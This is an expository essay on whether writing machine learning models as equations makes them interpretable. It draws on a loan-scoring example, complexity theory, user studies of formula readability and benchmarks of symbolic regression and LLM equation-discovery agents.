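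The definition gives awkward results when applied to lending. No principle of finance implies that a missed payment should cost 0.8 points, so even the regression would fail to meet it. If it is enough to know what a quantity stands for, as with the stored energy, the network also meets the definition, because we know that its output estimates the probability of repayment. Rowan and Doostan intend their definition only for the physical sciences, and acknowledge that elsewhere people mainly want to know how outputs depend on inputs. The refused applicant wants to know this. The bank's validators are closer to the scientist's position, since supervisors want them to examine the theory behind a model where they can.

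Buijsman raises a difficulty with equations themselves, which is that they work in both directions while explanations work in only one. The bank could truthfully tell its applicant that it would have approved her if she had owed $4,000. The regression supports the reverse just as well, because with her income and her missed payment held constant, a score of 0 implies debts of $4,000. Yet "if we had approved you, you would have owed $4,000" explains nothing. Buijsman argues that software does have a direction, because it needs the inputs before it can compute the output. A Python program therefore contains slightly more explanatory information than the bare equation, although a symbolic specification can easily supply the same information by labelling its inputs and outputs.

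He also describes explanations by constraint, in which mathematics explains a fact about many models at once. Suppose that a fraction r of a group would repay, and that the bank approves a fraction t of those people and a fraction f of the rest. Its approval rate for the group is then

a = rt + (1 − r)f

If a share r of a group's loan applicants would repay, and a model approves a fraction t of those who would repay and f of those who would default, the group's approval rate is rt + (1 − r)f. Two groups with different r but the same t and f must therefore have different approval rates unless t = f, in which case the model can't tell good borrowers from bad ones. No useful loan model can equalise t, f and the approval rate between such groups. The equation explains this limit for both the regression and the neural network, but it isn't the formula either model uses to make its decisions.

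### How hard it is to answer a question about a model

Interpretability can also mean that questions about a model are quick for a computer to answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. One of its questions is how few of a refused applicant's answers would have to change to reverse the decision.

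For a linear model this is easy. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a score of at least 0, where

score = −3 + 2J + H + A − 2M − 1.5D

and J, H, A, M and D are 1 for a steady job, a home of one's own, five years at the same address, a missed payment and heavy debts. An applicant with a steady job, a missed payment, heavy debts and neither of the other two scores −4.5. Without the missed payment she would gain 2 points, without the debts 1.5, and with a home or a longer stay 1 each. The three largest gains add up to exactly 4.5, so three changes are enough and two are not. With thousands of inputs, the software would only have to sort a longer list.

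For a decision tree, the software can count the conditions the applicant fails on each branch that ends in approval and take the lowest count. In a network the inputs interact. A missed payment might matter only if debts are heavy, so the software can't rely on a fixed ranking of gains. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units. Software can quickly check a proposed set of changes, but nobody knows a method that always finds the smallest set quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

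| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Fewest answers that guarantee the decision, whatever the others are | Fast | NP-complete | Probably harder still |
| Exact number of approved combinations, given some of the answers | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

#P-complete problems are counting problems that researchers believe to be even harder than NP-complete ones. Counting exactly is no easier for the linear model, the standard example of a readable equation, than for the network, and it is harder than for the tree. A fast method can closely approximate the count for linear models, but under standard assumptions no fast method can do so for networks.

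Part of the proof shows why notation makes no difference here. For inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 only if both x and y are 1, and max(0, 1 − x) swaps 0 and 1. A network built from such units can compute any logical formula. Logical formulas are already symbolic, yet deciding whether some set of inputs makes a given one true is a standard example of an NP-complete problem. Some questions are easier to answer for linear models and trees because their structure is restricted.

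The results concern how computation grows in the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues do not equate them with human understanding. Smaller cases may be manageable. Forty yes-or-no inputs have about a trillion combinations, but there are 10,700 ways to change three or fewer of an applicant's answers, and a bank could try all of them on a network in seconds. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies the same kind of complexity analysis to models that add up a separate curve for each input, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies it to combinations of several models.

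### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Developers sometimes offer a short equation as a summary of a much larger model. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation significantly simpler than its model must disagree with it on at least one input. He defines an explanation as a function g that takes the same inputs as the model f and approximates its outputs. He measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If g were simpler than f but agreed with it on every input, g's shortest program would also compute f and would be shorter than f's shortest program, which is impossible.

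The argument is valid, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. A model is always a perfect explanation of itself in this sense, and Rao notes that simple functions have equally simple perfect explanations. The limit therefore doesn't affect the regression or the five lines of the loan network, since neither formula is simpler than the model it describes. The theorem also doesn't imply that the error is common, since the summary might be wrong about one applicant in a billion.

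A random function gives an unrelated yes or no for every input, so only a full table of answers describes it. Rao claims that practically any explanation shorter than this table is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. That is too strong, because a program that stores nine-tenths of the answers and outputs "yes" for the rest is wrong for at most a tenth of the inputs. His counting argument does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

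Two of his assumptions limit what the theorem implies about equations. One is that a short program is easy to understand. The logistic map, 4x(1 − x), can be written in a few characters, but nobody can tell by looking at it what the value of x will be after fifty iterations. The other is that an explanation must predict the model's output. "A missed payment never raises the score" is true of the loan network for all applicants and is far simpler than the network. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't predict scores. An auditor may still find it more useful than an approximate formula that predicts them.

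Rao suggests that some proposed regulations demand something mathematically impossible. But a duty to explain individual decisions does not require the impossible, and Rao shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the analysis to models with random outputs, such as chatbots, and include how well the model performs. Apart from a small correction and a constant, their inequality for a question x with the answer y is

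−log Q(y|x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y|x)

Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to input x, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can compute from it the probability of every possible output. Given such an explanation, specifying y takes only about −log Q(y|x) more bits. If the model performs well and the explanation is short, y therefore has a short description. A complex answer has no short description, so a model that performs well on one cannot have a short, completely faithful explanation.

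If the right answer is an image whose shortest description takes 10 million bits, and the model gives it a probability of 2 to the power of −2 million, a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that one request would take about 8 million bits. That is a million characters, the length of a long book. Suzuki and Wang anticipate the objection that a long explanation could still be readable if it were regular, like "01" written a million times. Such a text could be replaced by a short loop that prints it, and the inequality rules out any explanation with a short equivalent.

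The inequality barely constrains explanations of loan decisions, because the answer is a single yes or no. Its shortest description is never long, so even a very short explanation can satisfy the inequality, however large the classifier. Suzuki and Wang conclude that institutions should assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete, except where a simpler and weaker model is acceptable. That is a reasonable reading of their result for text and images. For loan decisions, whether a simple model has to be weaker is an empirical question, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that it often does not have to be.

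Both theorems are about functions and the programs that compute them, so they apply equally to models written in Python and models written as equations.

### Describing behaviour instead

In *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) challenge closed-form expressions more directly, arguing that a curve that is easy to describe may have no simple formula. Their example is the stress in a strip of aluminium as a machine stretches it. Engineers read this curve in segments. At room temperature, the stress first rises in a straight line, then rises more slowly to a maximum as the metal deforms permanently, and finally falls until the strip breaks.

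They ran symbolic regression on the curve for 300 °C. The straight line y = 78.8 − 285x accounted for 53% of the variation in stress. To account for 97%, the software needed

y = 168 cos((7.23 − cos(e^(−421x)))(x − 2.03)) − 88.1

An engineer would struggle to find in this the point where the deformation becomes permanent, which she could see at once on a plot.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's own models are formulas that may contain freely shaped curves, which the reader views as plots. Two rules are meant to keep the formulas readable. A curve may act on any expression that is already readable, and arithmetic may combine two readable expressions only if they share no variables. They found that 86 of 100 well-known physics equations fit these rules. The loan regression fits them too, but the network does not, because every hidden unit uses all three inputs.

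*No Equations Needed* (Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, 2025) goes further and gives the reader no formula. It distinguishes the arrangement of symbols in an equation from a description of how the system behaves. One example is a population that can't permanently exceed 2.8. If it starts below 1.4, it grows faster and faster and then levels off. If it starts between 1.4 and 2.8, it grows more and more slowly, and if it starts above 2.8, it shrinks. Scientists usually find an equation first and then work out such a description, which takes expertise and may be impossible for a long equation. The paper's system, Semantic ODE, learns the description directly from data.

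They tested Semantic ODE and SINDy on the concentration of a drug in the blood. SINDy produced a compact equation, dx/dt = 5.56 − 43.10xt, with an average error of 0.112 over the period that the data covered. When they allowed it 15 terms, that error fell to 0.020, but the error for later times rose to 77.6. Semantic ODE had an error of 0.016 over the period of the data and 0.033 for later times. Its description showed that the peak concentration rises linearly from 0.6 to 1.3 as the starting level increases. It also showed that the predicted concentration never reached zero, which is biologically wrong. They set the final level to zero and retrained the model, and the error for later times fell to 0.015.

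This argument does apply to equations as such, because it concerns the work of inferring behaviour from symbols. It is weaker for a model like the loan regression, whose coefficients already describe its behaviour. Semantic ODE also handles only one changing quantity and can't represent lasting oscillations, although Kacprzyk's doctoral thesis, *Transparent machine learning for scientific modelling beyond closed-form equations* (2026), extends the approach to several quantities. A description contains only the features its designers thought to include, whereas people can also use a formula to answer questions the designers didn't foresee.

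### Using a formula that nobody can read

*D-CIPHER* (2022), a paper on equation discovery, calls closed-form differential equations transparent to experts because they are concise enough to inspect closely. A long formula may still be useful, because software can check it, differentiate it and put bounds on its output.

Consider everyone who earns at most $40,000, has missed at least two payments and has debts no larger than their income. For all of these people, the hidden units of the loan network satisfy

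h₁ ≤ 0.669, h₂ ≥ 0.425, h₃ ≤ 0.215, h₄ ≥ 0.549

Since h₁ and h₃ raise the score while h₂ and h₄ lower it, the score is at most

−1.1 + 2.3(0.669) − 1.9(0.425) + 1.2(0.215) − 1.7(0.549) = −1.04

If the bank requires a score of at least 0, it refuses all of them. The bank has thus proved a simple rule about its network without knowing what h₂ measures.

The highest score in this group is actually −1.41. The method gives a looser bound because its limit on h₁ is based on an applicant with no debts, while its limit on h₃ is based on one whose debts equal her income. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's rule against shared variables prevents this mismatch. The slack builds up in large networks, which helps explain why plain intervals did poorly in the TorchLean tests. Exact methods avoid it, but the complexity results imply that they can take impractically long.

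The reply shows that an unreadable formula can be useful. It is a weaker case for going back to equations, because the software needs only the model's operations and numbers, which ordinary PyTorch code also contains. The bank could not produce such a proof for a vendor's model that it can query but not inspect. To change that, a regulator would have to make vendors disclose their models' operations and weights, in whatever notation they already use.

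## Experiments on how well people understand equations

In experiments, people who saw a short equation got better at predicting a model's output but not at noticing when the model was wrong, and in some tests they got worse at this. Confidence was a poor guide to either ability. Most participants were members of the public working with very small models, and only some saw an equation. The others saw charts, decision trees or written explanations, which are only rough substitutes for equations.

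### Apartment prices with visible coefficients

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited online. The participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The regression used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, for some participants and eight for others. Some saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions. For ordinary apartments the rounded predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

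The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model to help them. For each of 12 apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see two coefficients guessed the model's predictions best, while those who could see eight did worse than people who saw none. The benefit of seeing the equation had disappeared at eight inputs, and many credit models have more than that.

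Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the visible two-input model more closely than the hidden eight-input one, but found no significant difference. People with a model did better on ordinary apartments than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was invented to test whether people would catch a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, which made its price far too high. People who saw the coefficients corrected the price less than people who did not, although seeing them should have made the error easier to spot. Nor did seeing the coefficients reliably make people more confident in the model's predictions. In the first experiment, those who saw a model with two coefficients rated their confidence 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than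 those given an eight-input model with its coefficients hidden. The difference was not significant in the second experiment, which repeated the test on 750 people with prices closer to the national median.

The other two experiments suggest why people missed the mistake. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer affected how well they corrected the model's mistake. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the price if they had no warning, but the difference was not significant among those who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers probably distracted people from the apartment. If so, a bank that shows its loan officers the regression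 could avoid the problem by flagging unusual applicants or asking for the officer's own judgment first.

The researchers themselves had designed the trap using the equation's coefficients, which showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this flaw would have been harder to find in a black box. An auditor with time to study a model may therefore benefit from an equation that only distracts someone making a quick decision. The experiments tested only quick decisions by laypeople using one kind of model.

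### Working out an answer by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to each work through the calculations of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, with two to five inputs. For the regression and the network, a form led them through every multiplication and addition. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, without providing a form. They analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.

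| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Slightly changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Every question had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would be right half the time. If everyone who couldn't do the calculation guessed, only about 27% worked out the regression's answer, and about 54% worked out the tree's. These figures are discouraging for a model about the size of the loan regression. For the original input, the regression's lead over the network was too small to be statistically significant. For the changed input, answers about the network were no better than chance, although its whole calculation was on the screen. A refused applicant is asking about a changed input when she wonders whether one missed payment made the difference.

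The test depended heavily on arithmetic, which a bank would leave to a computer. Some people spent more than half an hour on a network. A person may understand that b counts against the result but slip in the multiplication, or fill in every box correctly without understanding this. Slack and colleagues also used meaningless inputs, so participants could not notice absurd results. The experiment therefore measured calculation but not error-spotting or confidence.

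### What makes a formula hard to read

Which features of a formula cause the trouble? The survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, whom the researchers reached through university departments, Reddit and Twitter. The questions concerned 1,000 randomly generated formulas. One asked which of four numbers was closest to

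(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. (The answer is −41.) Others asked about behaviour, such as whether a formula stays within bounds as x varies from −1 to 1. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer.

The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted an equation to the result, as a percentage:

readability = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5n − 3.4f − 4.5c

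Here s counts variables, constants and operations, n counts only the operations, f counts the operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and c measures how far these nest directly inside one another. Adding "+ x" to a formula lowers its readability by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of the formula lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if this also deepens the nesting, which is about as much as adding nine or ten such terms.

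The loan regression's score has seven numbers and variables and six operations, which gives it a readability of 73.5. The loan network's readability is about 30 if the logistic function counts as a single operation. The second figure is only rough, because the survey included no logistic functions and no formulas nearly as long as the network's.

The equation explains only about half the variation in the scores, and the researchers fitted it to just 73 data points. The scores also combine accuracy with confidence, so a score of 60 could mean that everyone answered correctly with moderate confidence or that 60% did so with complete confidence. The penalty for nesting might therefore partly reflect people's unease about sines rather than their mistakes.

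Studies that only ask for opinions broadly agree with the survey. *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012) reports that people rated expressions as harder when they were longer and more nested, and as easier when they had a few compact blocks. This fits the idea that naming shared parts helps readers, although the study covered only 25 expressions. In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021), people rated a linear model with 14 inputs as harder to understand than a model with six readable parts and an unreadable remainder that supplied 10% of the prediction. The differences were small, but these readers apparently preferred a shorter account even though it was incomplete.

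People also differ over which formulas are readable. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), 61 engineering students repeatedly chose the more readable of two formulas for house prices or credit approval. A separate neural network learned from each student's choices to rank thousands of formulas. Two students' rankings differed by 0.13 on average, where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means no more agreement than chance, though some pairs differed far more. The real disagreement may be larger, because every student's network began with the same initial training.

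Neither the students nor the survey's respondents, whose formulas were random, knew what the variables stood for. These results therefore don't show how much easier a formula becomes when its terms mean something to the reader. Rowan and Doostan consider such meaning more important than length. None of the studies compared people's understanding of a formula with their understanding of a graph of the same function, so they neither support nor refute Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's case for curves.

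### Equations, rules and points tables

A bank that can write the same policy as weights or as rules has to choose which to show people. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first had 24 students think aloud while they used the weights of a linear model or the branches of a decision tree to predict an AI system's answers. Some students roughly multiplied and added the weights. Others looked only at whether each weight was positive or negative and whether the applicant's value was high or low. One student said that when the total was close to zero, "the exact math involved is too complicated for me".

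The main study had 340 participants, who predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Weights helped more with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped more with mushrooms, where they did not. People had trouble remembering the tree once it was off the screen. With either explanation, they found it harder to change an attribute to flip the answer than to predict the answer. In its European letter, the bank does this harder task for the applicant by telling her that debts of $4,000 would have been low enough.

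The advantage of weights for wine seems to conflict with the results of Slack and colleagues, whose participants did better with trees. But Slack and colleagues made people calculate each step, while Bin Rawshan and colleagues let them estimate. The weights and the tree also only approximated the network, so someone who applied either perfectly could still mispredict the network's answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe the results of earlier comparisons as equally mixed, with no form working best for every task and data set.

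A closer match to the loan example comes from Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*. Their equation for loan default multiplies seven quantities, each raised to a power. It begins with the total interest received to the power of 1.92, times total payments to the power of −1.77. They rewrote it in three simpler forms:

- a sentence that lists which quantities point to default when they are high and which when they are low
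- a scorecard that gives points for each warning sign
- a tally that counts the warning signs

Thirty-six people saw all four forms, along with four similar forms of a fraud model. With every form, people correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of their answers. The equation therefore didn't prevent this basic kind of understanding, but the question was easy, since the sign of an exponent is enough to answer it. People still rated the equation the hardest form to understand.

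The 14 respondents with a background in finance or risk chose the sentence for practical use in 57% of cases, the scorecard or tally in 29% and the equation in 14%. The 20 AI researchers chose the scorecard or tally in 72% of cases and the equation in 10%. With so few people, these percentages could easily change in a larger study. Respondents also didn't know that the scorecard and tally predicted default much less accurately than the equation, so their choices don't show which form they would want if its mistakes affected them.

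In the loan model, a high income also raises the predicted risk of default. This would have been a good test of whether people notice odd effects and which form makes them easiest to notice, but Lumadjeng and colleagues asked only about the direction of effects, ease of understanding and preference.

### Explanations written by language models

A bank could also keep its model as it is and have a language model explain it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind that explanation tools produce, including one about credit risk. Each participant saw the charts both alone and with a text about them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who had seen the fewest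 such charts before gained the most.

These measures cover only how people felt. Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the models better. The texts could also raise trust without explaining anything. The researchers had prompted the language model to mention any known improvements in accuracy, and its text about circuit boards included the claim that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That claim alone might make a reader trust the prediction more. Truss and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people with and without AI training put unwarranted faith in numerical explanations, which is a reason to be cautious about equations too.

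There is some evidence that written explanations improve real understanding. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, who turned the output of explanation tools into stories. Readers found the stories more convincing than the original output in at least 90% of cases. When the stories replaced charts of how much each input had contributed, readers tended to do much better on objective questions about the model's reasoning, but the change did not affect how often they agreed with its decisions. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports a similar gain in comprehension from adding a ChatGPT summary to a chart.

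If written explanations helped as much with equations as with charts, the notation would matter less to most readers, since a language model can describe Python code as well as a formula. None of these studies asked a language model to explain an equation, so this is an inference from charts.

### Professionals

Loan officers and clinicians might do better than the public, but the evidence on professionals is thin and mostly concerns other kinds of explanation. Truss and colleagues cite experiments in which heatmaps, pictures that highlight the areas a model relied on, improved experts' performance in factory inspection and medical imaging. They also cite radiology work in which written explanations from a language model led to more accurate diagnoses than no language model. That comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the explanation and how much from the advice. *Investigating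 the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study in policy work that found interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes.

Bank validators, who check a model's design and code, have a different task from the participants in these experiments, and they may have weeks to do it. A direct test would be to give one group of validators a training method in equations and another group the same method in Python, with a few errors planted in both, and count how many each group found. The experiments above all concern trained models or their outputs, so they provide no direct evidence for writing methods as equations.

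## Accuracy experiments with models learned as equations

A bank is unlikely to replace its network with a short equation if the equation is much worse at predicting who will repay. On tables of data such as loan records, readable models often come within a percentage point of opaque ones, although the gap may be growing with newer opaque methods. Short equations also work well for some physical systems, but none comes close to a network on images or text. Many experiments with learned equations test whether software can rediscover an equation that the researchers already know, so they don't measure this loss of accuracy.

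### How software searches for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for both the form of a formula and the numbers in it, whereas ordinary training adjusts only the numbers in a form the developer has chosen. PySR, a popular open-source program, searches by imitating evolution. It stores each formula as a tree and, by default, measures the formula's length by counting its variables, constants and operations, so x₁(1 − x₂) has length 5.

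Suppose the bank has data on some measure of borrowers' capacity to repay, and the measure happens to equal x₁(1 − x₂), the income left after debts. With the default settings in PySR's *API Reference*, the search would go roughly like this:

1. PySR generates random short formulas using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It keeps 31 separate populations of 27 formulas each.
2. It draws 15 formulas at random from one population and, 98% of the time, picks the best of them as a parent.
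3. It copies the parent and changes the copy at random. This mutation might swap an operation, delete a part or add one. It could turn 0.6x₁ into x₁(0.6 − x₂), for example. About 3% of the time, PySR instead exchanges parts between two parents, which is called crossover.
4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in its population.
5. After many such changes, PySR simplifies the formulas, merging 2 + 3 into 5, for instance. It also fits the constants in some of them by numerical optimisation, which here would move 0.6 to 1.
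6. Some of the best formulas migrate to other populations, and the cycle starts again, 100 times in all.

Throughout the search, PySR keeps a list of the best formula it has found at each length up to 30. It also tracks how common each length is and favours the rarer ones, so that long formulas don't crowd out short ones.

Derivatives help PySR only with fitting an equation's constants. A derivative measures how the loss changes as a constant goes from 0.6 to 0.61, but there is nothing halfway between a plus sign and a multiplication sign. So the efficient gradients that make it practical to train a billion parameters do not help PySR choose the equation's form.

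The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length. With three inputs, a constant and four operations, there are about 3.7 million formulas of length 9 and 460 billion of length 15, even before choosing values for the constants. Many of these are equivalent, but Virgolin and Pissis proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (2022) that the search problem itself is NP-hard. If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe, then no method can always find the best formula quickly. PySR may therefore fail to find an accurate short formula even when one exists.

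### Choosing a formula from the list

The user then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula. PySR helps by scoring each formula on how much it improves on the next shorter one in the list:

score = ln(loss of the shorter formula / loss of this formula) / (difference in length)

Suppose the list contains three candidates.

| Length | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | No shorter formula to compare |
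| 9 | 0.05 | ln(0.20 / 0.05) / 4 ≈ 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.045 | ln(0.05 / 0.045) / 6 ≈ 0.018 |

By default, PySR picks the formula with the highest score among those whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest. The limit here is 0.0675, which rules out the formula of length 5. PySR then picks the formula of length 9, which has an 11% higher loss than the formula of length 15 but six fewer symbols.

If the longest formula had a loss of 0.03 instead, the limit would fall to 0.045 and exclude the formula of length 9. PySR would then choose the formula of length 15, although its score would be only 0.085. The factor of 1.5 is a convention that ignores what a wrong decision costs the bank and whether a loan officer can read the result. Users can choose a different formula from the list, and a bank should probably look at several.

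### Recovering a known equation

Researchers often test symbolic regression software by generating data from a known equation and checking whether the software finds it. Language models complicate this test because they may have memorised the equation from a textbook. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents 239 problems designed to prevent this. In 111 of them, a physics equation is rearranged to solve for a different variable, much as one might rewrite F = ma as m = F/a. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a chemical reaction might follow an ordinary decay law plus an invented term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration.

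No method recovered more than 31.5% of the rearranged equations, or more than 28.1% of the partly invented ones in any single field. Numerical accuracy was often far better. On the materials problems, LLM-SR, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, found formulas that stayed within 10% of the right answer at every test point in 88% of cases, but only 20% of its formulas had the right form. Methods that recovered more equations also tended to predict better outside the range of the training data.

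Early attempts to improve on these results with language models made modest progress. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) tested an agent that looks for physical structure in the data before it searches for a formula. The agent recovered 42.3% of the rearranged equations with three attempts per problem and 35.1% with one attempt. PySR alone, without a language model, recovered 37.8%. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do. On the partly invented problems, *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) still found single-digit recovery rates for the methods it compared.

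Later in 2026, an agent that could run its own experiments did much better. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let a language model write and run programs to analyse the data before it submitted a formula. They compared this system with a version without the analysis, two other language-model systems, and PySR. All the language-model systems used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Method | Accurate outside the training range | Right form, ignoring negligible extra terms |
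|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| AgenticEvolve without analysis | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| SR-Scientist | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| LLM-SR | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| PySR | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

One problem concerned a population P that grows according to

P′ = P(a + bP + c sin ωt)

The standard fitting routine repeatedly converged to the wrong frequency ω. The other three constants are easy to fit once ω is fixed, so the agent tried many frequencies and kept the best, about 0.776. PySR found a different form for this equation, yet its error outside the training range was only 0.34% of the variance. That is accurate enough for many practical purposes, but a biologist using PySR's equation to determine whether the population follows a seasonal cycle could draw the wrong conclusion.

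Peng and colleagues ran each method only once per problem. They also selected equations of moderate length in which every term affects the data noticeably, so the agent might do worse on the full set. Their results still suggest that some of the earlier failures came from how the systems searched rather than from a lack of information in the data.

Broader comparisons confirm that a method can fit data well without recovering the true equation. *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods on 50 problems, allowing each method three hours per problem. The method with the best numerical fit, iMCTS, scored 77.9 out of 100 for fit within the training range and 42.2 for resemblance to the true equation. FePySR, a variant of PySR, had the highest resemblance score, 48.1, but scored only 59.8 for fit.

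The two scores are not directly comparable. The fit score is logarithmic, so 77.9 corresponds to a typical error of about a billionth of the variance. The resemblance score gives partial credit, so 48.1 doesn't mean that FePySR found 48% of the equations. But if a method fits the data to one part in a billion and still often has the wrong formula, the problem is clearly not a lack of accuracy. *L2G-SR* (2026), which uses small language models, reports the best numerical results among the systems it compares on LLM-SRBench, but its two main measures both concern fit.

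### Real measurements and unfamiliar systems

Some prediction tasks, such as a bank's, have no true equation to recover. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) therefore separated these tasks from scientific ones in *Call for Action*, which updates SRBench, a standard benchmark for symbolic regression. They ran 25 methods 30 times each on 24 data sets. Twelve involve scientific laws or regularities, and the other twelve are ordinary prediction problems, such as air pollution, for which nobody knows a formula.

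No method was best on every prediction problem. Most of the strongest ones fitted their constants by numerical optimisation, as PySR does. The results overstate the accuracy a bank could expect, because Aldeia and colleagues scored each method by its best run on the test data, and a bank would not know in advance which run that was. They also compared equation-finding methods only with one another. The first version of SRBench included standard machine-learning methods, but half of its prediction problems were variations on one family of data sets, which biased the results. The newer benchmark can therefore help a bank choose a symbolic regression program, but not decide whether to use one.

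On the scientific data, only one method retrieved one of the known laws, a relation between the brightness of certain stars and the period over which they vary. Even Kepler's six planets defeated the software. Among the formulas it found, the one closest to his law of orbital periods was

period = 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

where a is the size of the orbit. Both quantities are in standardised units, meaning that Aldeia and colleagues had subtracted the average and divided by the spread. The formula has ten symbols and fits the six planets almost perfectly. But tanh never exceeds 1, so the formula implies that no planet's period can exceed 2.76 units, however far it is from the Sun. Kepler's law has no such limit. The standardisation may have contributed to the failure, since a simple power law becomes longer when its variables are shifted.

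*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a benchmark from November 2026, comes closer to real discovery. It simulates 80 systems, such as two populations that compete through unmeasured food sources. A language-model agent had to choose experiments within a limited budget and propose equations with at most 16 fitted numbers. The agent was not told the form of the true equations or how many hidden quantities they contained. For most systems, success meant keeping the error below a tenth of the system's normal variation even on the hardest tests, which included longer runs and interventions the agent had never tried.

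OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. On the 64 systems without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while older equation-finding methods and neural networks together solved 14. So an equation can be more accurate than a network when data are scarce and the test goes beyond the available data. However, the test favours equations because equations generated all of the data, and the agents could choose their own experiments.

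Of the 230 equations that passed, 224 had different terms from the equations behind the simulation, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. The passing equations predicted the results of new experiments well, but a reader who took each term for a real mechanism would often have been wrong. This fits Rowan and Doostan's objection that a short formula need not describe a mechanism.

Ji and colleagues also found that the agents tended to keep revisions that fitted the existing data better, even when other revisions predicted better. In more than half of the failures, the experiments the agent had bought would have been enough to fit the true equations, but the agent had not come up with those equations.

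### Rudin's claim about tables of data

For a bank, the most relevant evidence comes from tables in which each column has a clear meaning. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls it a myth that models of such data must be opaque to be accurate. In her experience, simple classifiers often do about as well as complex ones on this kind of data once the inputs are sensibly prepared.

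Cynthia Rudin argues that if the data don't clearly favour one model, many different models will be almost equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be readable. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did.

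Rudin's claim covers more than equations. It includes rule lists, points tables and additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃)

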